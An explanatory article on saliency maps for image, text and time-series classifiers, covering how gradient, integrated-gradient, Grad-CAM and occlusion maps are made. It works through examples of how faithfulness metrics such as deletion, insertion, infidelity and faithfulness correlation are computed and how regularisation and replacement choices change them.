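# Faithfulness metrics for saliency maps and how regularisation changes them

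## Saliency maps, faithfulness and regularisation

A saliency map, or attribution, scores how much each part of an input mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. The parts are pixels in a photograph, words in a text, or points in time in a sensor recording. For photographs, people usually view the scores as a heatmap laid over the picture. Researchers in medical imaging use saliency maps often. For example, a heatmap over a breast scan should show what led a classifier to call the scan malignant.

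A saliency map is faithful to the degree that its scores match the model's actual dependence on each feature. Faithfulness metrics mostly test this by removing high-scoring features from the input and measuring how the model's output changes. The result depends on the map and on how the model was trained, particularly on regularisation, which is any change to training meant to make a model do better on new data. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) trained time-series classifiers with several kinds of regularisation. The models had similar accuracy but very different faithfulness scores.

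### Logits, confidence and accuracy

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses. For each photograph it computes one number per class, the logits, and the largest logit decides the prediction. Suppose the logits for one picture are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for horse. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

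Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$. The three probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the model predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.66. Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on photographs kept out of training, so 910 correct out of 1,000 is 91%.

Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest. Doubling every logit therefore leaves the model's predictions and accuracy unchanged, but it raises the confidence in "cat" for this picture from 0.66 to 0.86. The probability can also rise when the cat logit doesn't change. With the other two logits at 0 and −1, "cat" gets 0.84. Because a class's probability can be raised just by lowering the other classes' logits, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits to generate images typical of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Many maps also start from the logit, whereas many faithfulness metrics record the softmax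 probability, so a map and the metric used to grade it may concern different outputs of the same model.

### How the maps are made

The simplest saliency map is the input gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the sizes of the weights rank the pixels by importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives. One backward pass computes them all. For colour images, they took absolute values and kept the largest across the three channels at each pixel.

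The gradient describes only tiny changes, so it can be badly misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Setting the feature to 0 would lower the output by 0.993, to 0. But the curve has flattened out by $x = 1$, which is called saturation. The gradient there is about 0.034, so a gradient map would mark the feature as nearly irrelevant.

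Integrated gradients get round saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (often an all-black image) to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the derivative of the model's output $f$ with respect to feature $i$, taken at the point a fraction $t$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$. In the example, with a baseline of 0, this recovers the full 0.993, and in general the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. However, someone has to choose the baseline. For $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that a baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit equally between the two features, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to the second. Both results are valid, but they differ because they compare the input with different baselines.

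SmoothGrad addresses another defect of gradient maps, the speckle that covers most of them. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the derivative for a single pixel along a short path between two images that a person could not tell apart. The derivative swung sharply, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. They therefore add Gaussian noise to the image, compute the map, repeat this with fresh noise and average the maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range made the maps look better to them, though they had no ground truth to compare with, and they saw little further change beyond about 50 copies. They also allowed that the speckle might be faithful, since a network could depend on scattered pixels.

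Grad-CAM works further inside the network, at the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. This produces a blurry patch that highlights a region.

Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers each patch of the image in turn, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for image networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It is slow because every patch requires another run of the model. It also closely resembles the faithfulness metrics and shares a problem with them, since something has to replace the covered patch and the model will respond to the replacement too.

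### Faithful, plausible and well placed

A saliency map can convince people without accurately reflecting how the model reached its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the first property plausibility and the second faithfulness, and argue that researchers kept confusing the two. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They want faithfulness tests to exclude human judgement entirely, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade the map would not need it. They also exclude human-made answer keys, since these reflect what the model ought to do, and a map should be able to explain wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

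Localisation measures the overlap between a map and a region that people have marked as relevant, and the same objection applies to it. If annotators draw a box around a horse and the map fills the box, the localisation score is perfect, but the map is still unfaithful if the model was using something outside the box.

Guided Backprop is the standard example of a saliency map that looks right but is unfaithful to the model. It is a gradient map that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, which gives crisp outlines of the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained ImageNet classifier with random numbers, block by block from the output down, until no learned weights remained. The plain gradient map changed, but the Guided Backprop map stayed the same throughout and looked much like the output of an edge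 detector, an image filter that involves no model. When they trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) later narrowed this result. It used images built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backprop highlighted the object that mattered, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The test's outcome therefore depends on the data as well as the method, which makes it a poor basis for ranking methods in general. The original finding still holds for the images it was based on, because a map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomised cannot show what the model had learned.

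In the opposite case, a map looks broken but is faithful. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that about one fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a widely used image collection, carry a photographer's watermark in the lower left corner. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) examined a pre-deep-learning classifier trained on this collection, whose map for a horse picture had its highest scores on the watermark. When the watermark was edited out, the model no longer recognised the horse, and when it was pasted into a picture with no horse, the model classified the picture as a horse. The map was faithful, and the fault was the model's reliance on the watermark. A deep network trained for the same task had its high scores around the animals. Test accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because the test pictures carry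 the watermark too. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes such models as doing well on their test sets and failing in real use.

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training data, so that they know in advance what the model should depend on. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a small white square to the top left corner of every automobile picture in a training set and none of the cat pictures. On marked test pictures, the gradient map peaks on the square 96% of the time and the Grad-CAM map 100% of the time. On unmarked pictures, Grad-CAM still peaks in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the gradient map. The book concludes that Grad-CAM is the better detector of a hidden shortcut, which may be true for someone who wants to know whether a shortcut exists. But an unmarked picture has no square to push the prediction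 towards "automobile", so a map that peaks in the corner could be wrong about that prediction. Covering the corner and running the model again would show whether the prediction depends on it.

A saliency map can be faithful to a poor model. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven kinds of map on a breast MRI classifier with an accuracy of only 0.57 over three classes. Most of the class-specific maps marked the lesion in malignant cases, but their faithfulness scores differed considerably. The researchers note that the low accuracy limits how far the ranking of the maps applies to stronger models. It does not invalidate the test, because a faithful map should match the model regardless of the model's accuracy.

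Faithfulness is a matter of degree. A heatmap reduces a complicated function to one number per feature, so it loses information and will always misrepresent the model on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask how faithful a map is, for which model and on which inputs, and consider a perfectly faithful map unlikely to exist.

### From the true rule to the model to the map

In a 2023 paper on protein classifiers, *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful*, Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues compare three rankings of the same features. The horse and edge detector examples went wrong in different places, which this comparison can identify.

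One belongs to the true labelling rule $f$. Set feature $j$ of an input to zero and measure how far the correct answer moves; call the amount $\varepsilon_j$. With photographs this would mean blanking out pixels and asking people for the label each time, which is why hardly anybody does it. Another belongs to the trained model $\hat f$. Do the same with the model's output and call the amount $\hat\varepsilon_j$. The last is the map's own ranking, given by its scores $\hat r_j$. The model matches the truth on an input if, for every pair of features $j$ and $k$,

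$$\hat\varepsilon_j < \hat\varepsilon_k \iff \varepsilon_j < \varepsilon_k$$

and the map is faithful to the model if

$$\hat r_j < \hat r_k \iff \hat\varepsilon_j < \hat\varepsilon_k.$$

If both hold, the map also ranks features as the true rule does, and only then can we use it to learn about the world, for instance about which parts of a protein make it bind. Debugging a model requires only that the map match the model. In the horse classifier, the map matched the model but the model did not match the truth, since hiding the tag changes the model's answer but would not change a person's. With Guided Backprop, the map did not match the model.

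Accuracy concerns how well the model matches the truth, while faithfulness concerns how well the map matches the model. Test accuracy is weak evidence even that the model matches the truth. The condition concerns inputs with features removed, whereas a test set contains whole inputs, and a model can agree with the true rule on every test picture for the wrong reasons. Accuracy is no evidence that the map matches the model, since the condition does not include the true label.

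### What regularisation changes

A large network can fit almost anything. The networks that Adebayo and colleagues trained on shuffled labels in 2018 got more than 95% of their training examples "right" and did no better than guessing on the test set. Regularisation works against this kind of memorising. In its textbook form, training minimises the average error on the training examples plus a penalty,

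$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(\hat f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda R(\hat f),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of error on one example, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

An L2 penalty, often called weight decay, is the sum of the squared weights. It shrinks all weights, especially large ones. An L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it drives many weights to zero. Both should improve accuracy on new data by limiting the model's ability to fit chance patterns in the training set. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. The full network then behaves roughly like an average of many smaller networks, which tends to reduce overfitting.

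Other methods alter the training inputs. Gaussian input noise adds fresh random numbers to each example and keeps the label, which should make the output less sensitive to small disturbances and help the model generalise. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that it also makes gradient maps look cleaner, a finding about plausibility. Adversarial training searches for the small change to an input that hurts the model most, then trains on the altered input, usually alongside the original. It is meant to improve accuracy under attack and tends to reduce ordinary accuracy. The protein paper cites 2022 ImageNet accuracies of 71% for an adversarially robust classifier and 80.4% for an unregularised one.

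Label smoothing trains the model towards softer targets, such as 0.9 for "cat" and 0.05 for each of the other two classes on a cat picture, instead of 1, 0 and 0. The model is then no longer rewarded for driving the logits ever further apart, and the hope is that a less overconfident model makes fewer mistakes on new pictures. Mixup and CutMix combine two training images and their labels. Mixup blends the two pictures, while CutMix pastes a rectangle of one into the other, and a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label in the same proportions. The model sees many more distinct examples, and with CutMix it often has to recognise an object without seeing its most distinctive part.

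Any of these can change a faithfulness score even when the map is no better or worse. A change in confidence alone can do this. If hiding the ears in the cat picture lowers the cat logit from 2.0 to 1.0, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.66 to 0.42, a drop of 0.24. In the model with doubled logits, hiding the ears lowers the probability from 0.86 to 0.46, a drop of 0.40. The two models make the same predictions and their gradient maps rank the pixels identically, but a metric that measures the drop in probability gives the second a much better score.

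Regularisation can also change reliance, meaning which features the output depends on and how that dependence is spread. If a model comes to use whiskers and tail as well as ears, hiding the ears affects its output less, and a map that correctly shows the new spread is no less faithful than the old one. Regularisation can also change how the model behaves on perturbed inputs. A model trained on damaged pictures, for example, may keep its prediction no matter which part of the image a grey square covers. Finally, it can change how well the map tracks the model, for example by smoothing the function until the effect of a tiny change is a good guide to the effect of removing a feature. Only in this last case has the faithfulness of the map itself changed. These effects seldom occur separately. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a smoother model often brings the map closer to the model, and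 that some smoothness is usually necessary for good generalisation too, so the same training change can affect both the map's match to the model and the model's ability to generalise.

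## How a faithfulness score is computed

A saliency map is faithful if it ranks features by how much the model's output changes when they are removed. Testing this one pixel at a time would take 50,176 runs of the model for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph and would miss pixels that matter only as a group. Most faithfulness metrics therefore remove features cumulatively, starting with those the map ranks highest, and combine the resulting outputs into one score.

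### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the deletion and insertion metrics in *RISE* (2018), alongside a map-making method of the same name. They wanted tests without human judges. To compute a deletion score for one picture:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest score on the map to the lowest.
2. Replace the top pixel with a fixed value such as zero, run the model again and record the probability of the class in question.
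3. Replace the next pixel as well, record the probability again, and carry on until no original pixels remain.
4. Plot the probabilities against the number of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

A small area under the deletion curve is good, because it means the probability fell sharply as soon as the top-ranked pixels were removed. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise early and gives a large area.

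Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write both areas as averages. Let $x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{del}}$ be the input with its $k$ top-ranked features replaced, and $x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{ins}}$ the input with only those $k$ features left. With $d$ features and class probability $P_c$,

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} P_c\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{del}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} P_c\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{ins}}\big).$$

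Researchers usually remove pixels in batches to save time. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, for example, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) trace each curve in 100 steps. Many researchers also subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) do this in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, and they follow the original practice of setting deleted pixels to zero but inserting pixels into a blurred copy of the picture. The replacement value affects both areas.

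### A worked example

Suppose a model decides between "cat" and "dog" from four parts of a picture, each with the value 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. The dog logit is always 0, and the cat logit is

$$S = 3\,(\text{ears}) + 2\,(\text{whiskers}) + 1\,(\text{tail}) + 0\,(\text{background}) - 2.$$

With the whole image visible, the cat logit is 4 and the probability of "cat" is 0.98. A good map ranks the parts in the order ears, whiskers, tail, background, and a bad map reverses that order. Hiding the ears lowers the logit to 1 and the probability to 0.73, and hiding the whiskers as well lowers them to −1 and 0.27. Hiding the background, which the bad map ranks first, changes neither value.

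| Parts removed or restored | Deletion, good map | Deletion, bad map | Insertion, good map | Insertion, bad map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Area (mean of rows 1 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

The good map scores better on both metrics. Its insertion curve is the bad map's deletion curve with the points in reverse order. This holds for any ranking and its reverse if both metrics use the same replacement value.

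The areas depend only on the order of the scores. A map with the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 gets the same areas as one with 100, 2, 1 and 0, although the second map assigns nearly all the importance to the ears.

### Temporal Importance and Temporal Sub-sequences

For time series, Löffler and colleagues use two relatives of the deletion metric. Temporal Importance (TI), which they take from work by Melis and Jaakkola, follows the map's ranking strictly. It replaces the highest-ranked points one by one with the data's mean at that time step, and averages the class probability that remains:

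$$\mathrm{TI} = -\frac{1}{N L}\sum_{X \in D}\sum_{l=0}^{L} m^c(X'_l)$$

Here $D$ is a dataset of $N$ recordings, $L$ is the number of points removed, $X'_l$ is the recording after $l$ removals and $m^c$ is the softmax probability of the target class. The minus sign makes higher scores better. TI is essentially a deletion area averaged over a dataset, except that the inner sum starts at $l=0$. It therefore includes the probability for the untouched recording, so a more confident model starts with a larger deduction. If the four parts of the cat picture were four successive points in time, each with a mean of zero, TI would be −0.56 for the good map and −0.94 for the bad one.

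Temporal Sub-sequences (TS), a metric that comes from Schlegel and colleagues, removes a connected stretch around the single highest-ranked point and records the drop in probability:

$$\mathrm{TS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{X \in D}\big(m^c(X) - m^c(X')\big)$$

A sensor reading usually resembles the readings just before and after it, so removing one point may take away little information. Removing a stretch also takes out neighbours that hold similar information. In the example, suppose the stretch includes one neighbour on each side. The good map peaks at the ears, so TS removes the ears and whiskers, and the probability falls by 0.71. The bad map peaks at the background, so TS removes the background and tail, and the probability falls by 0.03.

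Any map that peaks at the ears would get 0.71, however it ranked the other three points. Löffler and colleagues warn that TS can give a misleading score when the important points are scattered or when a recording has several important stretches. They also note that each metric gives better scores to maps that resemble its own computation. TS suits maps that highlight continuous stretches, and they advise choosing between the two metrics according to the use.

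### Metrics that use the size of the scores

Faithfulness correlation tests whether the scores are proportional to the model's response. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it over subsets $S$ of the features, all of the same size. For each subset, they add up the map's scores, set those features to a baseline value and measure how far the output drops. The metric is the correlation between the sums and the drops:

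$$\operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\hat r_i,\;\; \hat f(x) - \hat f(x_{S \to x'})\Big)$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is the map's score for feature $i$, $\hat f$ is the model, and $x_{S \to x'}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to the baseline $x'$. In the cat example, the scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and we hide two features at a time. The scores for ears and whiskers add up to 5, and hiding both lowers the probability by 0.71. The scores for tail and background add up to 1, and hiding both lowers it by 0.03. Over all six pairs, the correlation between the summed scores and the drops in probability is 0.98. Reversing the scores gives −0.98. If we record the logit instead of the probability, each drop equals the summed score and the correlation is 1.

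Six pairs are easy to check, but a photograph has too many subsets to test them all. Bhatt and colleagues therefore draw subsets at random and caution that the estimate may be inaccurate.

Infidelity is stricter, because the scores have to predict the size of the change itself. Yeh and colleagues introduced it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). They subtract a random perturbation $I$ from the input, predict the change in output from the map, and average the squared error:

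$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Big(\sum_i I_i\,\hat r_i - \big(\hat f(x) - \hat f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

A lower score is better. The perturbation can replace the whole input with a baseline, replace only some features, or use a baseline that varies at random, and each choice gives a different metric.

Infidelity is sensitive to units. Suppose each perturbation hides a pair of parts, and the map gives the parts scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the output is the logit, infidelity is 0. If the output is the probability, infidelity rises to 8.4, because the map predicts drops of up to 5 in a quantity that can't exceed 1. A map of zeros gets a better score, 0.15, even though it ranks nothing. Rescaling the scores would fix this problem, but a study that doesn't rescale may be measuring units more than faithfulness.

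### Why metrics disagree about the same map

Two reasonable metrics can rank the same two maps in opposite order, even when their units match. In text classification, researchers often mark a small set of words as the model's reasons and apply two tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the marked words are removed, which should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only the marked words are kept, which should be small. Comprehensiveness corresponds to a single point on the deletion curve, and sufficiency to a single point on the insertion curve.

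A model might predict "cat" when it sees both ears or both eyes. One saliency map marks the two ears, which are enough to support the prediction alone, but removing them changes nothing because the eyes remain. Another marks one ear and one eye, which can't support the prediction alone, but removing them destroys it because neither pair is left intact. Sufficiency favours the first map and comprehensiveness favours the second, though neither map is wrong about the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals are possible between any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. It concludes that the word "faithful" doesn't settle which comparison should count, so whoever picks a metric has to justify it by what the map is for.

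A ranking also can't represent every kind of dependence. Møller and colleagues show that one ranking can be the best at every point of the insertion curve if the best set of $n$ features always lies inside the best set of $n+1$, a condition they concede is arguably unrealistic for many real models. For example, if the model above also had a tail that weakly supported "cat" on its own, the best single feature would be the tail but the best pair would be the ears or the eyes, so no ranking could be the best at both points.

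Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 kinds of map on three image collections and found large disagreements between metrics. Guided Backprop, whose maps can resemble an edge detector's output, did better on deletion than ordinary integrated gradients, with an area of 0.17 against 0.26. But its faithfulness correlation was almost exactly zero, and its maps hardly changed when the researchers asked about a different class. The comparison is a little uneven, since they ran Guided Backprop only on a convolutional network and averaged integrated gradients over that network and a vision transformer. Still, the most likely explanation is that removing an object's outline damages most predictions, whether or not the map reflects anything specific to the model.

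The correlations were all low. The highest was 0.21, for integrated gradients averaged over 16 random noise baselines. This method also ranked first on deletion and insertion, with areas of 0.09 and 0.46.

### Probability, accuracy or a changed label

Deletion, insertion, TI and TS all record a probability. Other metrics remove features in the same way but record a different quantity, and the choice matters when models differ in confidence.

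Flip-based metrics record when the predicted label changes. Møller and colleagues use one called the Minimal Deletion Set, which is the share of the input that must be deleted before the model predicts another class. In the cat example, the label flips after two of the four parts are deleted using the good map, a share of 0.50, but only after all four are deleted using the bad map, a share of 1. Doubling both logits would change every probability in the table but not these shares. However, a flip-based score does not measure changes in confidence that leave the label the same, such as a fall from 0.99 to 0.51.

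Accuracy-based metrics need a whole dataset. Schinagl and colleagues remove the same percentage of every picture and plot the share that the model still classifies correctly. Removing the highest-ranked regions first should make accuracy fall quickly, and removing the lowest-ranked first should keep it high as long as possible. An accuracy curve begins at the model's ordinary test accuracy, so a more accurate model starts higher, while a probability curve begins at the model's confidence.

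Papers don't always distinguish predictive accuracy from the probability a model assigns to a class. Löffler and colleagues describe a faithful map as one that "correlates with predictive accuracy", but their formulas for TI and TS contain only the softmax probability, and they use the true label only if someone chooses it as the target class.

### The random-ranking baseline

The useful result is how far a map's areas are from those of a random ranking. Averaged over all 24 possible orders of the four parts, the insertion area is 0.74 and the deletion area is 0.52. The good map's insertion area of 0.91 is therefore 0.17 above chance, while the bad map's 0.53 is 0.21 below.

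The random score depends on the model. Suppose a new model has the same weights for ears, whiskers, tail and background, but a constant of +1 instead of −2. Its probability for "cat" never falls below 0.73, however much we hide. The correct ranking now has a deletion area of 0.83, which is worse than the 0.70 that the completely wrong ranking got on the original model, but still better than the 0.89 that a random ranking gets on the new model. If we compared only the raw scores, we would wrongly conclude that the new model's map is the worse of the two.

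For a real photograph, researchers can shuffle the pixels several times and average the results. For faithfulness correlation, the average over all shuffles of the scores is zero, so raw values are easier to interpret. Shanklin and colleagues also cite work that grades the metrics themselves by how often each one ranks a faithful explanation above a random one.

Some metrics need a further control because the map determines how much of the input stays visible. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies this problem in language-model metrics that keep each word with a probability equal to its score. Consider two maps of a three-word text, one with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and one with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They rank the words identically, but the metric keeps an average of 2.4 words under the first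 map and 0.6 under the second. The first map will tend to look more sufficient because the model receives more of the text.

To correct this, they raise all of a map's scores to a power chosen so that every map keeps the same expected share of the words. To keep half the text, the power would be about 3.3 for the map with high scores and 0.42 for the map with low scores. They then repeat the test for different shares and include a map of random scores in the comparison.

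Image metrics can have the same weakness. The average drop percentage, which Schinagl and colleagues report alongside their curves, measures how much confidence the model loses when the image is multiplied by the map. A map that is close to its maximum almost everywhere leaves the image nearly intact, so it scores well without identifying which regions matter.

### Comparing maps and comparing models

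Petsiuk, Das and Saenko used the curves to compare several maps of the same goldfish picture for one classifier. Schinagl and colleagues likewise define the metrics for a fixed, trained classifier. The metrics were built for this use, in which every map is scored on the same model. The starting confidence and the response to blanked-out pixels are therefore the same for every map, so any difference in score has to come from the maps.

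None of this holds when someone compares two models. Møller and colleagues applied the same methods to four ImageNet classifiers, three of them convolutional networks and one (ViT) a vision transformer. Their scores, insertion area minus deletion area, show how much depends on the model:

| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.253 |
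| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.332 |
| Input gradient | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.325 | 0.158 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.468 |

Methods can be compared fairly within a column. RISE beats integrated gradients on ResNet50 and loses to it on ViT, and Møller and colleagues suggest that RISE's smooth, rounded maps suit some architectures better than others. Differences across a row are much harder to interpret. RISE may be less faithful to ConvNeXt than to ResNet50, or ConvNeXt's predictions may change less when pixels are removed, which would flatten the curves for any map.

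The flip-based results suggest that the model accounts for at least part of the difference in scores. With all three methods, more of the picture had to be removed to change the label on ConvNeXt than on ResNet50: 44% compared with 24% for RISE, 53% with 31% for integrated gradients, and 21% with 17% for Ra-NEM. A random ranking on each model would help to separate the model's effect from that of the saliency maps, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

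A random baseline doesn't make two models fully comparable. It corrects for part of a model's resistance to missing features, as we saw with the model with the higher constant, but not for differences in confidence. If we double the logits of the original cat model, the deletion area of the correct map improves from 0.31 to 0.26, while that of the random ranking stays at 0.52. The map's lead over chance grows from 0.21 to 0.26 only because the model is more confident, so anyone comparing models also has to check their confidence.

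### Maps optimised for the curves

If a small deletion area and a large insertion area define a good map, one could train a network to produce maps with those properties. The ranking step makes this difficult because sorting has no useful gradient. A small change in a pixel's score usually leaves the order unchanged, but occasionally it abruptly swaps two pixels. In 2026, two groups addressed this problem with smooth approximations to sorting.

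Møller and colleagues built Ra-NEM, an explainer network attached to a frozen classifier. During training, it ranks the pixels, keeps a random number of the top ones, replaces the rest and learns to keep the probability of the predicted class high. It had the highest average score of the methods they tested, 0.494 against 0.422 for RISE, and led on three of the four classifiers. On VGG16 it came fifth, with 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE. Training for a metric therefore doesn't guarantee the best score on it, and Ra-NEM's score isn't an upper limit on what a map could score. Møller and colleagues think the reason is that Ra-NEM predicts each map in one pass, without testing perturbed copies of the picture as RISE does.

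Ra-NEM also passed a version of the randomisation check. After the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, the new maps had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the old ones. Ra-NEM stayed ahead on ConvNeXt when they replaced pixels with noise, zeros or a blur, but its training had used all three, which weakens this evidence.

Schinagl and colleagues trained a similar explainer, AHA, directly on both areas. They were concerned that if AHA could rank single pixels freely, it might find fine patterns that happen to break the classifier instead of the parts the classifier normally uses. The resulting map would explain very little despite an excellent deletion score. They therefore made AHA rank square regions during training, varied the size and position of the squares, and penalised isolated peaks.

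They then tested AHA on metrics outside its training objective, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures and a vision transformer. On insertion minus deletion, AHA scored 0.716 and TIS, a method that masks parts of the input and isn't trained on the curves, scored 0.565. On ROAD, which fills removed regions with a noisy estimate from their surroundings, AHA scored 0.555 and TIS 0.543. On MAS, which accounts for the size of the scores, AHA scored 0.471 and TIS 0.230, but MDA, another method that optimises the curves picture by picture, scored 0.497. The scales differ, so the gaps aren't directly comparable. AHA's advantage doesn't look like purely an artefact of its objective, although its lead over TIS on ROAD is very small.

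Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with a strict reading of faithfulness. They used an AHA explainer trained for one vision transformer to explain a related one, without retraining. Its maps scored 0.650 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.715 for an explainer trained on the model being explained and 0.624 for MDA, which had optimised its maps on that model. Schinagl and colleagues reason that related classifiers rely on similar parts of an object, which may well be true. It also means that a map can score highly by finding the object that most classifiers would use, without capturing what is particular to the model under study.

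DiffIG is a variant of integrated gradients that replaces the straight path from baseline to picture with paths from a generative model. A predictor trained on the insertion score minus the deletion score steers those paths, and Kavak and Wachinger point out that this training target is almost the same quantity as DiffIG's own test metric. In the original experiments, DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of the best score with the steering switched off, so most of the score probably came from averaging over many paths. On faithfulness correlation, which played no part in the training, DiffIG scored −0.0025 on 370 pictures of pets. Two rival methods were just as close to zero, and the test used absolute values of the scores, which removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class. The result shows only that DiffIG's gain on the insertion and deletion curves brought no visible gain on faithfulness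 correlation, not that optimisation made the maps worse.

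## How the removal of features affects the score

Like occlusion maps, deletion and insertion metrics have to replace the removed pixels with something, because a convolutional network needs a number at every position. The model's output therefore reflects both the loss of the original pixels and the values that replaced them. The model also has to classify images unlike those in its training data.

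In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, misclassified the image whether they covered the most important regions, the least important or a random selection. It answered "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", apparently because of the pattern of black squares.

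The way features are removed can make a faithfulness test useless. In one experiment, researchers used LIME, a method that covers random combinations of image regions and fits a linear model to the outputs. They covered the regions ranked highest by each of four maps: ResNet-50's own LIME map, one from a copy trained from a different random start, one from a vision transformer, and one with random scores. Covering these regions changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate for all four maps, so the test couldn't tell a real map from a random one.

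Vision transformers allow a cleaner test. They process a picture as a set of patches, so a researcher can leave some out without replacing them, which isn't possible with convolutional networks. When Jain and colleagues did this, removing patches according to the transformer's own map changed its predictions fastest, and removing them according to the random map had little effect.

Words are easier to remove than pixels, but a text with words missing is still unusual. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the simple example of a language model trained to label single words as positive or negative, where a word's importance is measured by replacing it with a blank marker. The marker never appeared in this training, so the model's response to it, and every importance score calculated from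 that response, depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings.

Hase and colleagues argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the features is clearly what causes confidence to fall. They therefore reject how researchers often describe the problem, as not knowing whether confidence fell because information was lost or because the input looked strange. They object instead that the score partly reflects settings nobody meant to measure, when people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. They count regularisation strength among the settings that affect a network's behaviour.

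### How the replacement changes the ranking

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) applied the deletion metric to a ResNet-50, using more than 15 kinds of saliency map and over 2,000 ImageNet images. They tried 11 replacements for the removed pixels, including zero, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the maps changed so much that a researcher could favour a method by choosing the replacement. Rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer.

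How we remove features can change their ranking even in a linear model, where we know exactly what each feature does. Take two features with values 1 and 5 and weights 3 and 1, so the logit is 3 + 5 = 8. Setting each feature to zero lowers the logit by 3 and 5 respectively, so the second feature should rank first. Multiplying the gradient by the input and using integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both give this order. If we instead subtract a random amount averaging 0.5 from each feature, the logit falls on average by 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first should rank first, as it does in a plain gradient map.

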